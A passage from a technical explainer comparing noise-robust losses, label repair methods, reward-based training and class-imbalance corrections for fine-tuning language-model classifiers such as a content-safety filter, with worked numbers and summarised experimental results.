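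Backward correction replaces the loss $\ell$ with a weighted combination of the losses for both possible labels:

$$\ell^{\leftarrow}(h,1)=\frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell(h,1)-\rho_1\,\ell(h,0)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},\qquad \ell^{\leftarrow}(h,0)=\frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell(h,0)-\rho_0\,\ell(h,1)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

Averaged over the noise, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label, a stronger guarantee than forward correction has. But the minus sign in the formula lets the loss fall without limit as the probability of the recorded label approaches 1. If a message is labelled "unsafe" and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.98, the corrected loss is −1.78. A model that can memorise its training set can therefore keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of the recorded labels.

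Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on IMDB film reviews, flipping 5% of the labels in one direction and either 10% or 40% in the other. They trained small networks from scratch, as was usual in 2016. With 40% flips, a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 71.4% under plain cross-entropy. Forward correction with the true rates gave 84.7% and backward correction 83.6%. With 10% flips, all three were within half a point of each other. Part of the corrections' advantage at 40% probably comes from moving the decision cutoff. Under plain cross-entropy, the model predicts the class that lost 40% of its labels only when that class's true probability exceeds 0.82. The experiment did not include a model trained with plain cross-entropy and given an adjusted cutoff, which would have shown how much the changed loss adds.

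The benefit is smaller when label errors occur naturally. On a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, forward correction scored 69.8% and cross-entropy 68.9%. Training on just 50,000 clean labels gave 75.2%. Fine-tuning the forward-corrected model on those clean labels gave 80.4%, so training on the noisy labels first still helped.

Both corrections depend on accurate noise rates. Patrini and colleagues also estimated the rates from the most confident outputs of a model trained on the noisy labels, but *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) says this approach relies on strong assumptions. On handwritten digits with 60% label flips between similar digits, forward correction scored 97.3% with the true rates and 64.9% with estimated ones.

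Forward correction also does not prevent memorisation. Zhang and Sabuncu show that if a network can fit every training label separately, the corrected loss is lowest when it gives each recorded label a probability of 1, just as with ordinary cross-entropy. Developers should therefore still watch for when performance on held-out data starts to fall.

### Losses that are robust by design

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss noise-tolerant if the model that minimises it on noisy labels is the same one that minimises it on clean labels. For two classes and symmetric noise, it is enough that the losses for the two labels always add up to a constant, $C$. The average loss for a message with true label $y$ is then

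$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(h,y)+\rho\,\big(C-\ell(h,y)\big)=(1-2\rho)\,\ell(h,y)+\rho C.$$

Below a noise rate of 50%, the noise only shrinks and shifts the loss, so the best model does not change. Cross-entropy fails this condition. Mean absolute error meets it, because for a model that outputs probabilities it equals $2-2\pi$, and the values for the two labels always add up to 2. (Minimising it is the same as maximising an expected reward of 1 for matching the label.)

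The guarantee is weaker when the noise rates differ. The average mean absolute error on noisy labels is linear in $h$, so the best output is 1 if $\tilde\eta$ is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. With noise rates of 5% and 30%, the output switches at a true probability of 0.69, the same point as with an uncorrected cutoff. Mean absolute error is safe here only if no message has a true probability between 0.5 and 0.69. Zhang and Sabuncu's general condition is that some model must achieve zero loss on clean labels, which is impossible when some messages are ambiguous.

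Mean absolute error can also be very slow to train. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached 38.3% accuracy at best in 2,000 passes through the clean training data. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.9% after 7. They therefore proposed generalised cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal L_q=\frac{1-\pi^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

which approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and is half the mean absolute error at $q=1$. The push on the recorded label's score is $\pi^q(1-\pi)$. The table compares the three losses, with mean absolute error halved to put it on the same scale.

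| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q=0.7$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The gradient of mean absolute error with respect to the label's probability is constant, but its gradient with respect to the score is largest when that probability is 0.5, as the last column shows. Zhang and Sabuncu refer to the first gradient when they explain the loss's robustness by saying that it treats every example equally. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) disagrees, but it refers to the second when it argues that the loss emphasises examples whose labels have a probability near 0.5. The second gradient also explains the slow training. When the model gives a label a probability of 0.02, the example has almost no effect on training, whether the label is a mistake or is correct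 for a hard message.

Generalised cross-entropy reduces this conflict but does not remove it. A larger $q$ gives more protection against noise but makes training harder, so the developer has to choose $q$ by testing. All these losses rely on the model giving wrong labels a low probability. Once the model has learned an annotator's prejudice, it gives the prejudiced labels a high probability, and the loss no longer limits their influence on training.

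### Replacing labels and weighting annotators

Another approach is to repair the dataset before training on it. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, use the language model itself to find and replace suspicious labels. The model answers every question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. A checker compares both answers with the recorded label, keeps the example if they are consistent and marks it as suspect if not. For each suspect, the method retrieves the most similar trusted examples, shows them to the model and asks again. A review step combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one into a new label. Finally, the method ranks the relabelled examples by the average uncertainty of the retrieved-context answer over its $N$ tokens,

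$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}),$$

and keeps the more confident half. It then fine-tunes on these and the trusted examples together.

Luo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, after corrupting 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, plain fine-tuning scored 59.5%, 47.5% and 37.3% at these noise levels, and RobustFT scored 68.2%, 68.0% and 67.6%. The model scored 65.3% before any fine-tuning, so most of RobustFT's advantage at high noise levels comes from preserving the model's original accuracy.

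A comparison on FPB, a set of financial texts, supports the same point. One baseline, SelfLabel, scored 82.8% at every noise level, which suggests that it trained on the model's own answers and ignored the recorded labels. RobustFT did better at 30% noise (84.4%) but worse at 50% (80.5%).

RobustFT thus assumes that the model is usually right when its answer differs from the label. This is reasonable for exam questions but riskier for a moderation policy that departs from common usage, where the model may reject correct labels that follow the policy. Like confident learning, the checker misses wrong labels that reflect a bias the model shares.

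REALM instead uses the annotators' identities. Ghiasvand and colleagues give each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 and model that annotator's labels as

$$P(\tilde y\mid x,i)=\beta_i\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. A reliability of 1 means that the label follows the model's prediction, and 0 means that it is a random guess. Training minimises $-\log P(\tilde y\mid x,i)$ over the model's parameters and all the reliabilities together, without clean labels. With two answers, this is forward correction with a separate symmetric noise rate for each annotator, $\rho=(1-\beta_i)/2$, learned during training.

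Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on crowdworkers' judgements of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. They used the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the 250-million-parameter Flan-T5 scored 92.4% with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. With every label kept, it scored 93.5% with REALM, 84.9% with fine-tuning on majority votes, and 91.6% with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates before training. Training on the gold labels gave 96.3%. Choosing the most and least reliable workers makes differences in reliability unusually easy to exploit. On GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions in Reddit comments, REALM made no meaningful difference.

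REALM's largest gains come from simulations whose conditions favour it. In one simulation on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. Those two were far worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time, though Ghiasvand and colleagues call them near-random. About 63% of the labels were wrong, and the largest model scored 26.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.5% with REALM. When two of the three annotators were reliable, the scores were 75.1% and 77.7%.

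REALM also estimates reliability least well on yes-or-no tasks. On PIQA, it gave the good annotator a reliability of just 0.28. Accuracy there depended heavily on the learning rate for the reliabilities, rising from about 42% at a rate of 0.1 to 66% at 0.5.

The formula assumes that each annotator is equally reliable on every message and guesses evenly when wrong. An annotator who chooses "safe" whenever in doubt does not fit these assumptions. If most annotators share a prejudice against a dialect, the formula could assign low reliabilities to the few who understand it and label it correctly.

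### Labels written by language models

Developers increasingly use large language models to label training data for smaller ones. These errors are systematic, since one model with one prompt tends to make the same kind of mistake throughout a dataset. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, August 2026) studies this problem in named entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places, diseases and other entities in a text. Most words are not part of any name, so the classes are heavily imbalanced.

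The trained models inherited the errors of their annotators. On OntoNotes, which has 18 entity types, prompting a large model gave an F1 of 66.2. A smaller model fine-tuned on the large model's labels scored 65.5, while one fine-tuned on clean labels scored 82.0. The other three datasets showed the same pattern, and the model fine-tuned on the large model's labels always scored within about three points of the large model.

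The kind of error depended on the prompt as well as the dataset. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, labelled Wikipedia text, the errors with one prompt were fairly mixed, while 64% of those with another were false positives, or spans wrongly marked as names. In a set of medical abstracts, most errors with one prompt were missed names. A developer who changes the labelling prompt therefore needs to measure the noise rates again.

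General-purpose robust losses barely helped. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on three sets of machine-made labels for each dataset. On every dataset, the average score with generalised cross-entropy was within half a point of the average with ordinary cross-entropy. This is probably because the small model learns the systematic errors too, so it does not assign the wrong labels low probability.

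Their own method drops suspicious words from the loss during training. As the paper defines the rule, when the model's prediction disagrees with the label, the word stays in training if the model's confidence in its prediction is above a threshold and drops out if it is below. Confident learning does nearly the opposite, treating a confident disagreement as a sign of a wrong label. The method sets the threshold by fitting two overlapping distributions to the confidence values, and it can use separate thresholds for different errors. One version considers only possible missed names, where the label marks a word as not part of a name but the model predicts that it is.

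Choosing the best version for each dataset raised the average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but a developer should expect smaller gains because the best of the six versions was chosen using the test results. The version for missed names, which Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend as the default, changed the four averages by +1.1, −0.2, +0.8 and +0.9. Using a single threshold for all disagreements lowered F1 from 69.6 to 64.4 on the medical abstracts, probably because typical confidence differs between names and ordinary words. The experiments used only encoder models, which label existing text, so the gains may not carry over to models that generate their answers.

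In 9 of the 12 sets of labels, the best version targeted the most common type of error, but identifying that type requires some clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a small clean set is more useful for fine-tuning than for choosing between models.

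## What changes when the same labels become rewards

The repairs described so far keep supervised fine-tuning but change its loss or data. A developer can instead use the same labels as rewards. If every message in the dataset has a label, this is equivalent to supervised training with a different loss.

### Expected reward as a supervised loss

With a reward of 1 for matching the recorded label and 0 otherwise, only one term of the expected reward remains:

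$$J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,r(a,\tilde y)=\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x).$$

Mean absolute error, $2-2\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$, is therefore $2-2J$, so minimising it is the same as maximising the expected reward $J$. A reward of +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch changes the objective to $2J-1$, which has the same best policy.

A classifier that replies with one of two words assigns a probability to each word before it answers, so a program can compute the expected reward and its gradient exactly. PPO and GRPO estimate that gradient from sampled answers, and if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01, about 99 in 100 samples will have the other label.

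Sampling becomes necessary if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the label is then a sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to list. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in such tasks as a workaround for an objective that developers cannot differentiate directly. If PPO beats cross-entropy on a two-word classifier, mean absolute error is also worth trying, since it has the same objective as PPO apart from the limit on updates and any entropy bonus.

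### Symmetric noise

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\rho$. A correct label rewards the model with probability $p$, and a wrong label rewards it with probability $1-p$. The expected noisy reward is

$$(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p)=(1-2\rho)\,p+\rho.$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for measured accuracy. As long as $\rho$ is below one half, policies rank in the same order under noisy labels as under clean ones, so the best policy does not change, but the differences between policies shrink. At 20% noise, a model that is always right earns 0.8 and one that is always wrong earns 0.2. At 40% noise, a real difference of five points between two models appears as one point.

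GRPO keeps this property when there are only two answers. Flipping the label swaps the ones and zeros in a group of sampled rewards, which reverses the sign of every advantage. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the update averaged over the noise therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2\rho$ but keeps its direction.

Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, but symmetric noise leaves its cutoff at 0.5, so with enough data and a flexible model it leads to the same decisions as the reward's best policy. Any advantage for rewards under symmetric noise must therefore come from models too limited to fit the noisy probabilities, or from what happens during training. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that the reward's best policy gives the likelier answer a probability of 1, so it discards any information about uncertainty.

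### Unequal noise rates and limited data

Under class-conditional noise, the reward shrinks by a different factor in each class: $1-2\rho_0$ for truly safe messages and $1-2\rho_1$ for truly unsafe ones. At the earlier noise rates of 5% and 30%, these factors are 0.9 and 0.4, so an improvement on safe messages raises the reward 2.25 times as much as an equal improvement on unsafe ones. This does no harm if the model can classify every message correctly. If it cannot tell some safe and unsafe messages apart, the reward favours calling them safe, the same bias as the 0.69 cutoff found earlier.

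The outcome is worse when annotators miss most of a class. In the earlier example where they marked 300 of 500 unsafe messages "safe", the factor for unsafe messages is −0.2, and the policy with the highest reward calls every message safe. Cross-entropy would assign "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 for clearly unsafe messages and 0 for safe ones, so a cutoff below 0.4 could still separate them. No cutoff can separate them under the highest-reward policy, because it assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0 for every message.

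*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* proves tolerance to class-conditional noise between two classes only if both noise rates are below one half and some model achieves zero loss on the clean labels. Ambiguous messages break that second condition. If noise varies between messages but not between classes, and no model achieves zero loss, the paper proves only an upper bound on the chosen model's clean loss. With a worst noise rate of 30%, this bound is 2.5 times the lowest possible clean loss.

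Limited data is a separate problem. The guarantee holds for an average over unlimited fresh labels, but a real dataset has one fixed label per message, so a model gets the maximum reward by reproducing every label, including the wrong ones. For two classes, the paper bounds the extra error from limited data by a term that grows as $1/(1-2\rho)$, which is 1.7 when the noise rate $\rho$ is 20% and 5 when it is 40%. The bound assumes that the model can represent only a limited range of labellings, so it offers little assurance for a network large enough to memorise its training set.

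The paper's experiments show the limits of the guarantee. They used small networks trained from scratch on 20,000 IMDB film reviews with symmetric noise, and the results are averages over six runs.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 15% | 77.3% | 85.0% |
| 30% | 64.7% | 73.5% |

Mean absolute error was clearly better on noisy labels, but still lost almost 15 points at a noise rate that should not change the best policy.

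### Wrong labels and hard cases

The larger difference between the two objectives is how strongly each example affects training. From here on, $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient with respect to that label's logit has magnitude $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ for the expected reward, the same as for halved mean absolute error. At $p=0.01$, these magnitudes are 0.99 and 0.0099.

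In the earlier example, 475 of 9,500 harmless messages are wrongly labelled "unsafe", and the model gives each message a 0.02 probability of being unsafe. Under cross-entropy, the wrong labels contribute a total gradient of 466 on the logit, and the correct ones contribute 181 in the opposite direction. Under the reward, every label contributes a gradient of size 0.0196, whether it is right or wrong, so the totals are 9 for the wrong labels and 177 for the correct ones. The correct labels therefore outweigh the wrong ones by 19 to 1, the same ratio as their numbers.

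The same weighting also slows learning from correct labels to which the model gives a low probability. Suppose the model meets a threat phrased in unfamiliar slang, correctly labelled "unsafe", and gives that label a probability of 0.01. The reward's pull is again 0.0099, the same as if the label were wrong. If each update moved this message's score by a tenth of the pull, raising the probability to 0.5 would take about 56 updates with cross-entropy and about 1,080 with the reward. From a starting probability of 0.001, it would take about 79 and 10,100 updates respectively. A higher learning rate would speed up learning on hard cases, but also on borderline ones by just as much.

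A loss that depends only on $p$, the probability the model assigns to a label, cannot distinguish improbable labels that are noise from those that are valuable new information. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about supervised fine-tuning, which corrects the model equally strongly in both cases. Reward training also treats the two cases alike, but it corrects the model weakly in both. The choice between the objectives therefore depends on whether one expects the improbable labels to be mostly noise or mostly new information.

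A developer can estimate what share of the improbable labels are wrong by relabelling a sample of those with the lowest probabilities. Suppose the model has learned the general pattern in the 10,000-message example but misses 25 of the 475 unsafe messages with correct labels. Among the "unsafe" labels to which it assigns a low probability, 475 are wrong and 25 are right, so weakening them reduces the influence of 19 wrong labels for every correct one. If annotators had mislabelled only 0.1% of the harmless messages, there would be about 10 wrong labels and the same 25 right ones, and weakening them would do more harm than good. Even when most of the improbable labels are wrong, weakening them may not be worthwhile, because catching the 25 missed threats could be the reason for training the filter.

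Tolerance to symmetric noise requires only that opposite labels on the same message pull equally hard, so a loss can have it without neglecting hard cases. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) discusses the unhinged loss, which is linear in the scores and so pulls equally on every label, whatever its probability. Correct labels still outweigh wrong ones on similar messages, and the slang threat gets full weight. But each wrong label also keeps its full pull, which gives a large network more opportunity to memorise it, and nothing in the loss stops the scores from growing without limit. The weak pull of the expected reward slows that memorisation but also causes the neglect of hard cases.

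### Digit classifiers trained from rewards

Two experiments from 2026 measure this disadvantage on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) trained a small network to guess the digit, using only feedback on whether each guess was right. This is harder than training with a label for every image, since a wrong guess leaves nine possibilities. Osband also used the true labels to compute the exact gradients of expected reward and cross-entropy, to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of sampling.

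More guesses per image lowered the error rate of ordinary reward training only to that of the exact reward gradient, which was still higher than that of cross-entropy. The shortfall therefore comes from the objective as well as from sampling error. The reward gradient is the cross-entropy gradient with each image multiplied by $p$, which favours images that the network already classifies well. The cross-entropy gradient itself contains a factor of $1-p$, so the size of the reward gradient depends on $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0099 for an image classified correctly 99% of the time and 0.25 for one at 50%. Osband's claim that the first image gets more of the gradient is therefore true only of the multiplier $p$. Compared with cross-entropy, the reward gradient is reduced most for images that the network gets badly wrong.

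Osband's method multiplies each update by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the answer's advantage times its surprisal, $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, so its gate is 0.99 if its advantage is 1 and 0.01 if its advantage is −1. For high-probability answers, the gate stays near one half. Rare successes therefore count about twice as much as routine ones, and rare failures hardly count. The gate closed roughly half the gap to cross-entropy, and the benefit persisted with 100 guesses per image.

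Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, goes further. The method standardises the scores of a group of candidate answers to give $u_i$, computes a target probability for each candidate,

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\text{old}}\,e^{u_i}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{old}}\,e^{u_j}},$$

and trains the model towards the target with cross-entropy. The pull on each candidate is $q_i-p_i$, which falls to zero once the model reaches the target. With two candidates and a probability of 0.01 for the recorded label, the target is about 0.07. On MNIST, with one guess per image and 20 random seeds, the final error was 2.9% with this method, 5.3% with ordinary reward training and 5.9% with GRPO, which loses its group comparison when there is only one guess.

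Neither experiment added wrong labels. On clean digits, a label that the model gives low probability is nearly always correct but hard to predict, so moving towards cross-entropy should help. The table applies the formulas to a classifier with two answers to show what might happen with noisy labels. It uses exact averages over the answers and a baseline of zero for Osband's method.

| Objective | Pull at $p=0.01$ | Pull at $p=0.5$ | Pull at $p=0.99$ |
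|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Expected reward | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.099 |
| Delightful policy gradient | 0.0098 | 0.17 | 0.0050 |
| Target policy optimisation | 0.059 | 0.38 | 0.0086 |

The first column gives the pull of a wrong label on a message that the model already classifies confidently and correctly, and the last column gives the pull of a correct label. The wrong label outweighs the correct one by 99 to 1 under cross-entropy, about 7 to 1 under target policy optimisation and 2 to 1 under the delightful policy gradient. The two are equal under the expected reward and GRPO. GRPO also gives hard cases a larger share of the training, which makes it look like a good compromise, but it learns nothing from a group of sampled answers unless at least one matches the label. At $p=0.01$, a group of eight answers contains no match 92%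 of the time.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* arranges the objectives on a single scale. It expands the logarithm as

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Keeping only the first term gives the expected reward, up to a constant, and keeping all of them gives the log-likelihood that cross-entropy maximises. At $p=0.01$, the pull is 0.0099 with one term, 0.077 with eight and 0.47 with 64. The paper presents each extra term as an improvement, which is probably true when the checker is reliable. When some labels are wrong, each extra term also restores some of the sensitivity to noise that the expected reward avoids.

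### Weighting fine-tuning by the model's own probability

A supervised developer can approach the reward objective from the other side. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as that of a reward equal to $1/p$ for a match, which becomes enormous when $p$ is small. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels this by multiplying the loss by $p$:

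$$\mathcal L_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\text{sg}(p)\,\log p.$$

The notation sg means training treats the factor as a constant, so the gradient is $-\nabla p$. For a single-token label, DFT is therefore exactly expected-reward training without sampling.

For longer answers, DFT lies between the two objectives. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of 100 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003, and the model would learn almost nothing from a reward for matching all of it. DFT instead weights each token by its own probability. When Wu and colleagues weighted by the whole answer's probability, a small mathematics model averaged 15.8% on five tests, no better than before training, compared with 31.6% when they weighted by token.

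*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found DFT unstable outside mathematics. Examples with high probabilities gain weight during training, which raises their probabilities further. The model drifts away from its starting point while learning from a shrinking part of the data. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty, $\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model.

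| Task and model | Before training | Supervised | DFT | Anchored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 | – | Wu and colleagues |
| Factual questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | – | Wu and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medical questions, Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
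| Programming, Llama 2 7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 | Zhu and colleagues |

All figures are average accuracies in per cent, and the anchored results for mathematics and medicine come from runs with 10,000 training examples. DFT gained a great deal in mathematics and did worse than no training at all on the factual, medical and programming tasks. (A second table in the anchored fine-tuning paper puts its medical score lower still, at 26.0%.)

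*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. It compares objectives in areas where models start with different amounts of knowledge, measured by the average probability that the model gives to the training answers before fine-tuning. This average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters. Maximising probability worked best on mathematics, cross-entropy worked best on the puzzles, and there was no clear difference on medical reasoning.

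Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on mathematics when trained with ordinary cross-entropy that left out every token with a probability below 0.2. It averaged 36.5% when trained to maximise probability and 22.7% with full cross-entropy. The gains over full cross-entropy therefore seem to come from ignoring improbable tokens.

In a worked mathematical solution, many of those tokens do not matter. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A one-word safety label has no such filler, so ignoring the label means ignoring the whole example. The large gains in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that DFT would help with classification. In addition, none of these experiments included deliberately wrong labels.

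The average probability that a model assigns to the labels is still a useful check before training, provided that the developer computes it separately for each label. If a model gives 0.99 to the correct answer on the 95% of messages that are safe and 0.01 on the 5% that are unsafe, the overall average is 0.94. That average could be mistaken for strong prior knowledge, even though the model almost never identifies unsafe messages, which are the class that matters.

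The medical result for anchored fine-tuning is the most relevant to classification because the tests were multiple-choice. The penalty alone does not explain the gain, since ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of penalty scored 31.0%. The gain did not require sampling either. Anchored fine-tuning took about 40 minutes, while the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO took 51 hours and reached 32.5%. DAPO, another such algorithm, matched anchored fine-tuning at 42.3% but took almost 22 hours. Anchoring raises memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though a LoRA version used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%.

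For a single label, however, the anchor does little to help with a hard case. Its pull on the label's score is $\lambda(p_{\text{base}}-p)$, which is zero at the start of training. If the original model gave the slang threat's label a probability of 0.01, the anchor pulls the probability back toward 0.01 as training raises it, which makes the label harder to learn. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on what the original model knows.

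Other ways of combining the objectives also leave the developer with a similar choice. *GFT* (2026) multiplies the loss by $p$ only when $p$ is below a threshold, so probable labels keep the full cross-entropy gradient and improbable ones get the weaker gradient of the reward. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes adding some cross-entropy to a robust loss that learns too slowly. With one part cross-entropy to nine parts expected reward, the gradient on the label's logit at $p=0.01$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.11, both for wrong labels and for hard cases. When Zhu and colleagues added the ordinary supervised loss to DFT, accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.5% to 16.8% as the weight of that loss rose from 0.01 to 10, while the medical results fluctuated between 34% and 37%.

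Li, He and colleagues point out that all weights of this kind can weaken the influence of a wrong label but never reverse it. Their own method, SCALE, first fine-tunes the model normally and freezes the resulting changes. It then learns how strongly to apply each change to each token, including in reverse, by making the model's predictions less uncertain. In mathematics, it beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points on three models. Their analysis shows that reducing uncertainty strengthens the helpful changes only if the model already favours the correct answer. If the model favours the wrong one, as it does with the slang threat, SCALE should strengthen the mistake.

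## Rare classes and few labels under both kinds of training

With clean labels, cross-entropy trains a model to give each message its true probability of being unsafe, however rare unsafe messages are. When they are rare, few messages get a high probability. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are unsafe and a model starts by giving each one a 0.5 probability of "unsafe". The 9,500 safe messages contribute a total gradient of 4,750 towards lowering the model's "unsafe" scores, and the 500 unsafe ones contribute 250 towards raising them. If the model cannot yet tell messages apart, its probability of "unsafe" falls until the two totals are equal, at 0.05. A message then gets a probability above 0.5 only if its text contains evidence more than 19 times as common in unsafe messages as in safe ones.

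A filter that blocks at 0.5 therefore lets through many suspicious messages. This keeps the number of mistakes low, but gives a missed threat no more weight than a false alarm. A lower cutoff fixes the problem if the model ranks messages well, but some models don't. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) describes fine-tuning on database prediction tasks where between 4% and 12% of the training examples were positive. The models usually reached very high accuracy but a low AUROC, which means they ranked examples poorly, and changing the cutoff can't fix that.

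### Weights, resampling and focal loss

Class weights multiply each example's loss by a factor that depends on its label:

$$\mathcal L=-w_{\tilde y}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x),\qquad w_c=\frac{N}{2N_c},$$

where $N_c$ of the $N$ messages have label $c$. With 500 unsafe and 9,500 safe messages, the weights are 10 and 0.53, so each class contributes half of the total. The odds of "unsafe" that a well-fitted model gives are then 19 times the true odds.

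Resampling changes how often the model sees each class, and on average it gives the same loss as weighting the classes by the same ratio. With oversampling, the model sees each unsafe message 19 times as often, which makes the wording easier to memorise. Undersampling keeps only 500 of the safe messages, and the 9,000 it drops may include the harmless jokes that most resemble threats.

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. With $p$ as the probability of the recorded label, it is

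$$\text{FL}=-\alpha_{\tilde y}(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $\alpha$ is a class weight and $\gamma$ sets how quickly easy examples lose influence. At $\gamma=2$, the extra factor is 0.0004 for a label with a probability of 0.98 and 0.96 for one with a probability of 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on improbable labels, the opposite of the reward's $p(1-p)$ weighting.

That makes focal loss risky when labels are noisy. In the earlier example, where 5% of safe messages are mislabelled and the model gives every safe message a 0.02 probability of "unsafe", the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones by 2.6 to 1 under cross-entropy and by about 2,400 to 1 under focal loss with $\gamma=2$ and equal class weights. Under this focal loss, the wrong and correct labels balance only when the model gives safe messages a 0.25 probability of "unsafe", five times the noise rate.

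Focal loss does not always solve the imbalance either. In *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama-based classifier for three kinds of bias in text still misclassified many examples of the rarer classes when trained with focal loss or a related asymmetric loss. Training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each kind of bias worked better.

### Logit adjustment and prior correction

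Logit adjustment corrects the model's raw scores, or logits, for the class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given the text is proportional to the class's frequency times the probability of the text within that class. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses this to remove the first factor by subtracting its logarithm from the logit $z_c$:

$$z_c'=z_c-\tau\log P_{\text{train}}(c).$$

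With 5% positives and $\tau=1$, this raises the logit for "unsafe" relative to "safe" by $\log 19$, or 2.94, which is the same as lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) cites a proof that the adjustment minimises the balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) explains that $\tau$ controls the trade-off between balanced error and ordinary error. It also describes a version that builds the offset into the training loss, which makes the model learn a larger margin for the rare class.

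A developer should use only one of these full corrections. Balanced class weights and logit adjustment each multiply the odds by 19. Together they multiply the odds by 361, so the filter would block a message with a 0.3% chance of being unsafe.

Balanced training also changes what the outputs mean. To recover true probabilities, the developer replaces the class odds used in training with the real ones:

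$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}=\frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{use}}(1)/P_{\text{use}}(0)}{P_{\text{train}}(1)/P_{\text{train}}(0)}.$$

After balanced training, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is unsafe. If 5% of real messages are unsafe, the true odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. On a forum where only 1% are unsafe, the same output corresponds to a probability of 8%. Blocking messages at a true probability of 50% requires an output cutoff of 0.95 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

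According to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), the correction is valid only if the model's outputs match the class probabilities in its training data. A model that has memorised its training set does not meet this condition. If it gives a threat a probability of 0.0001, multiplying the odds by 19 raises the probability only to 0.0019. The correction also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), this is doubtful when the rare class has few examples.

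### Weighting noisy labels

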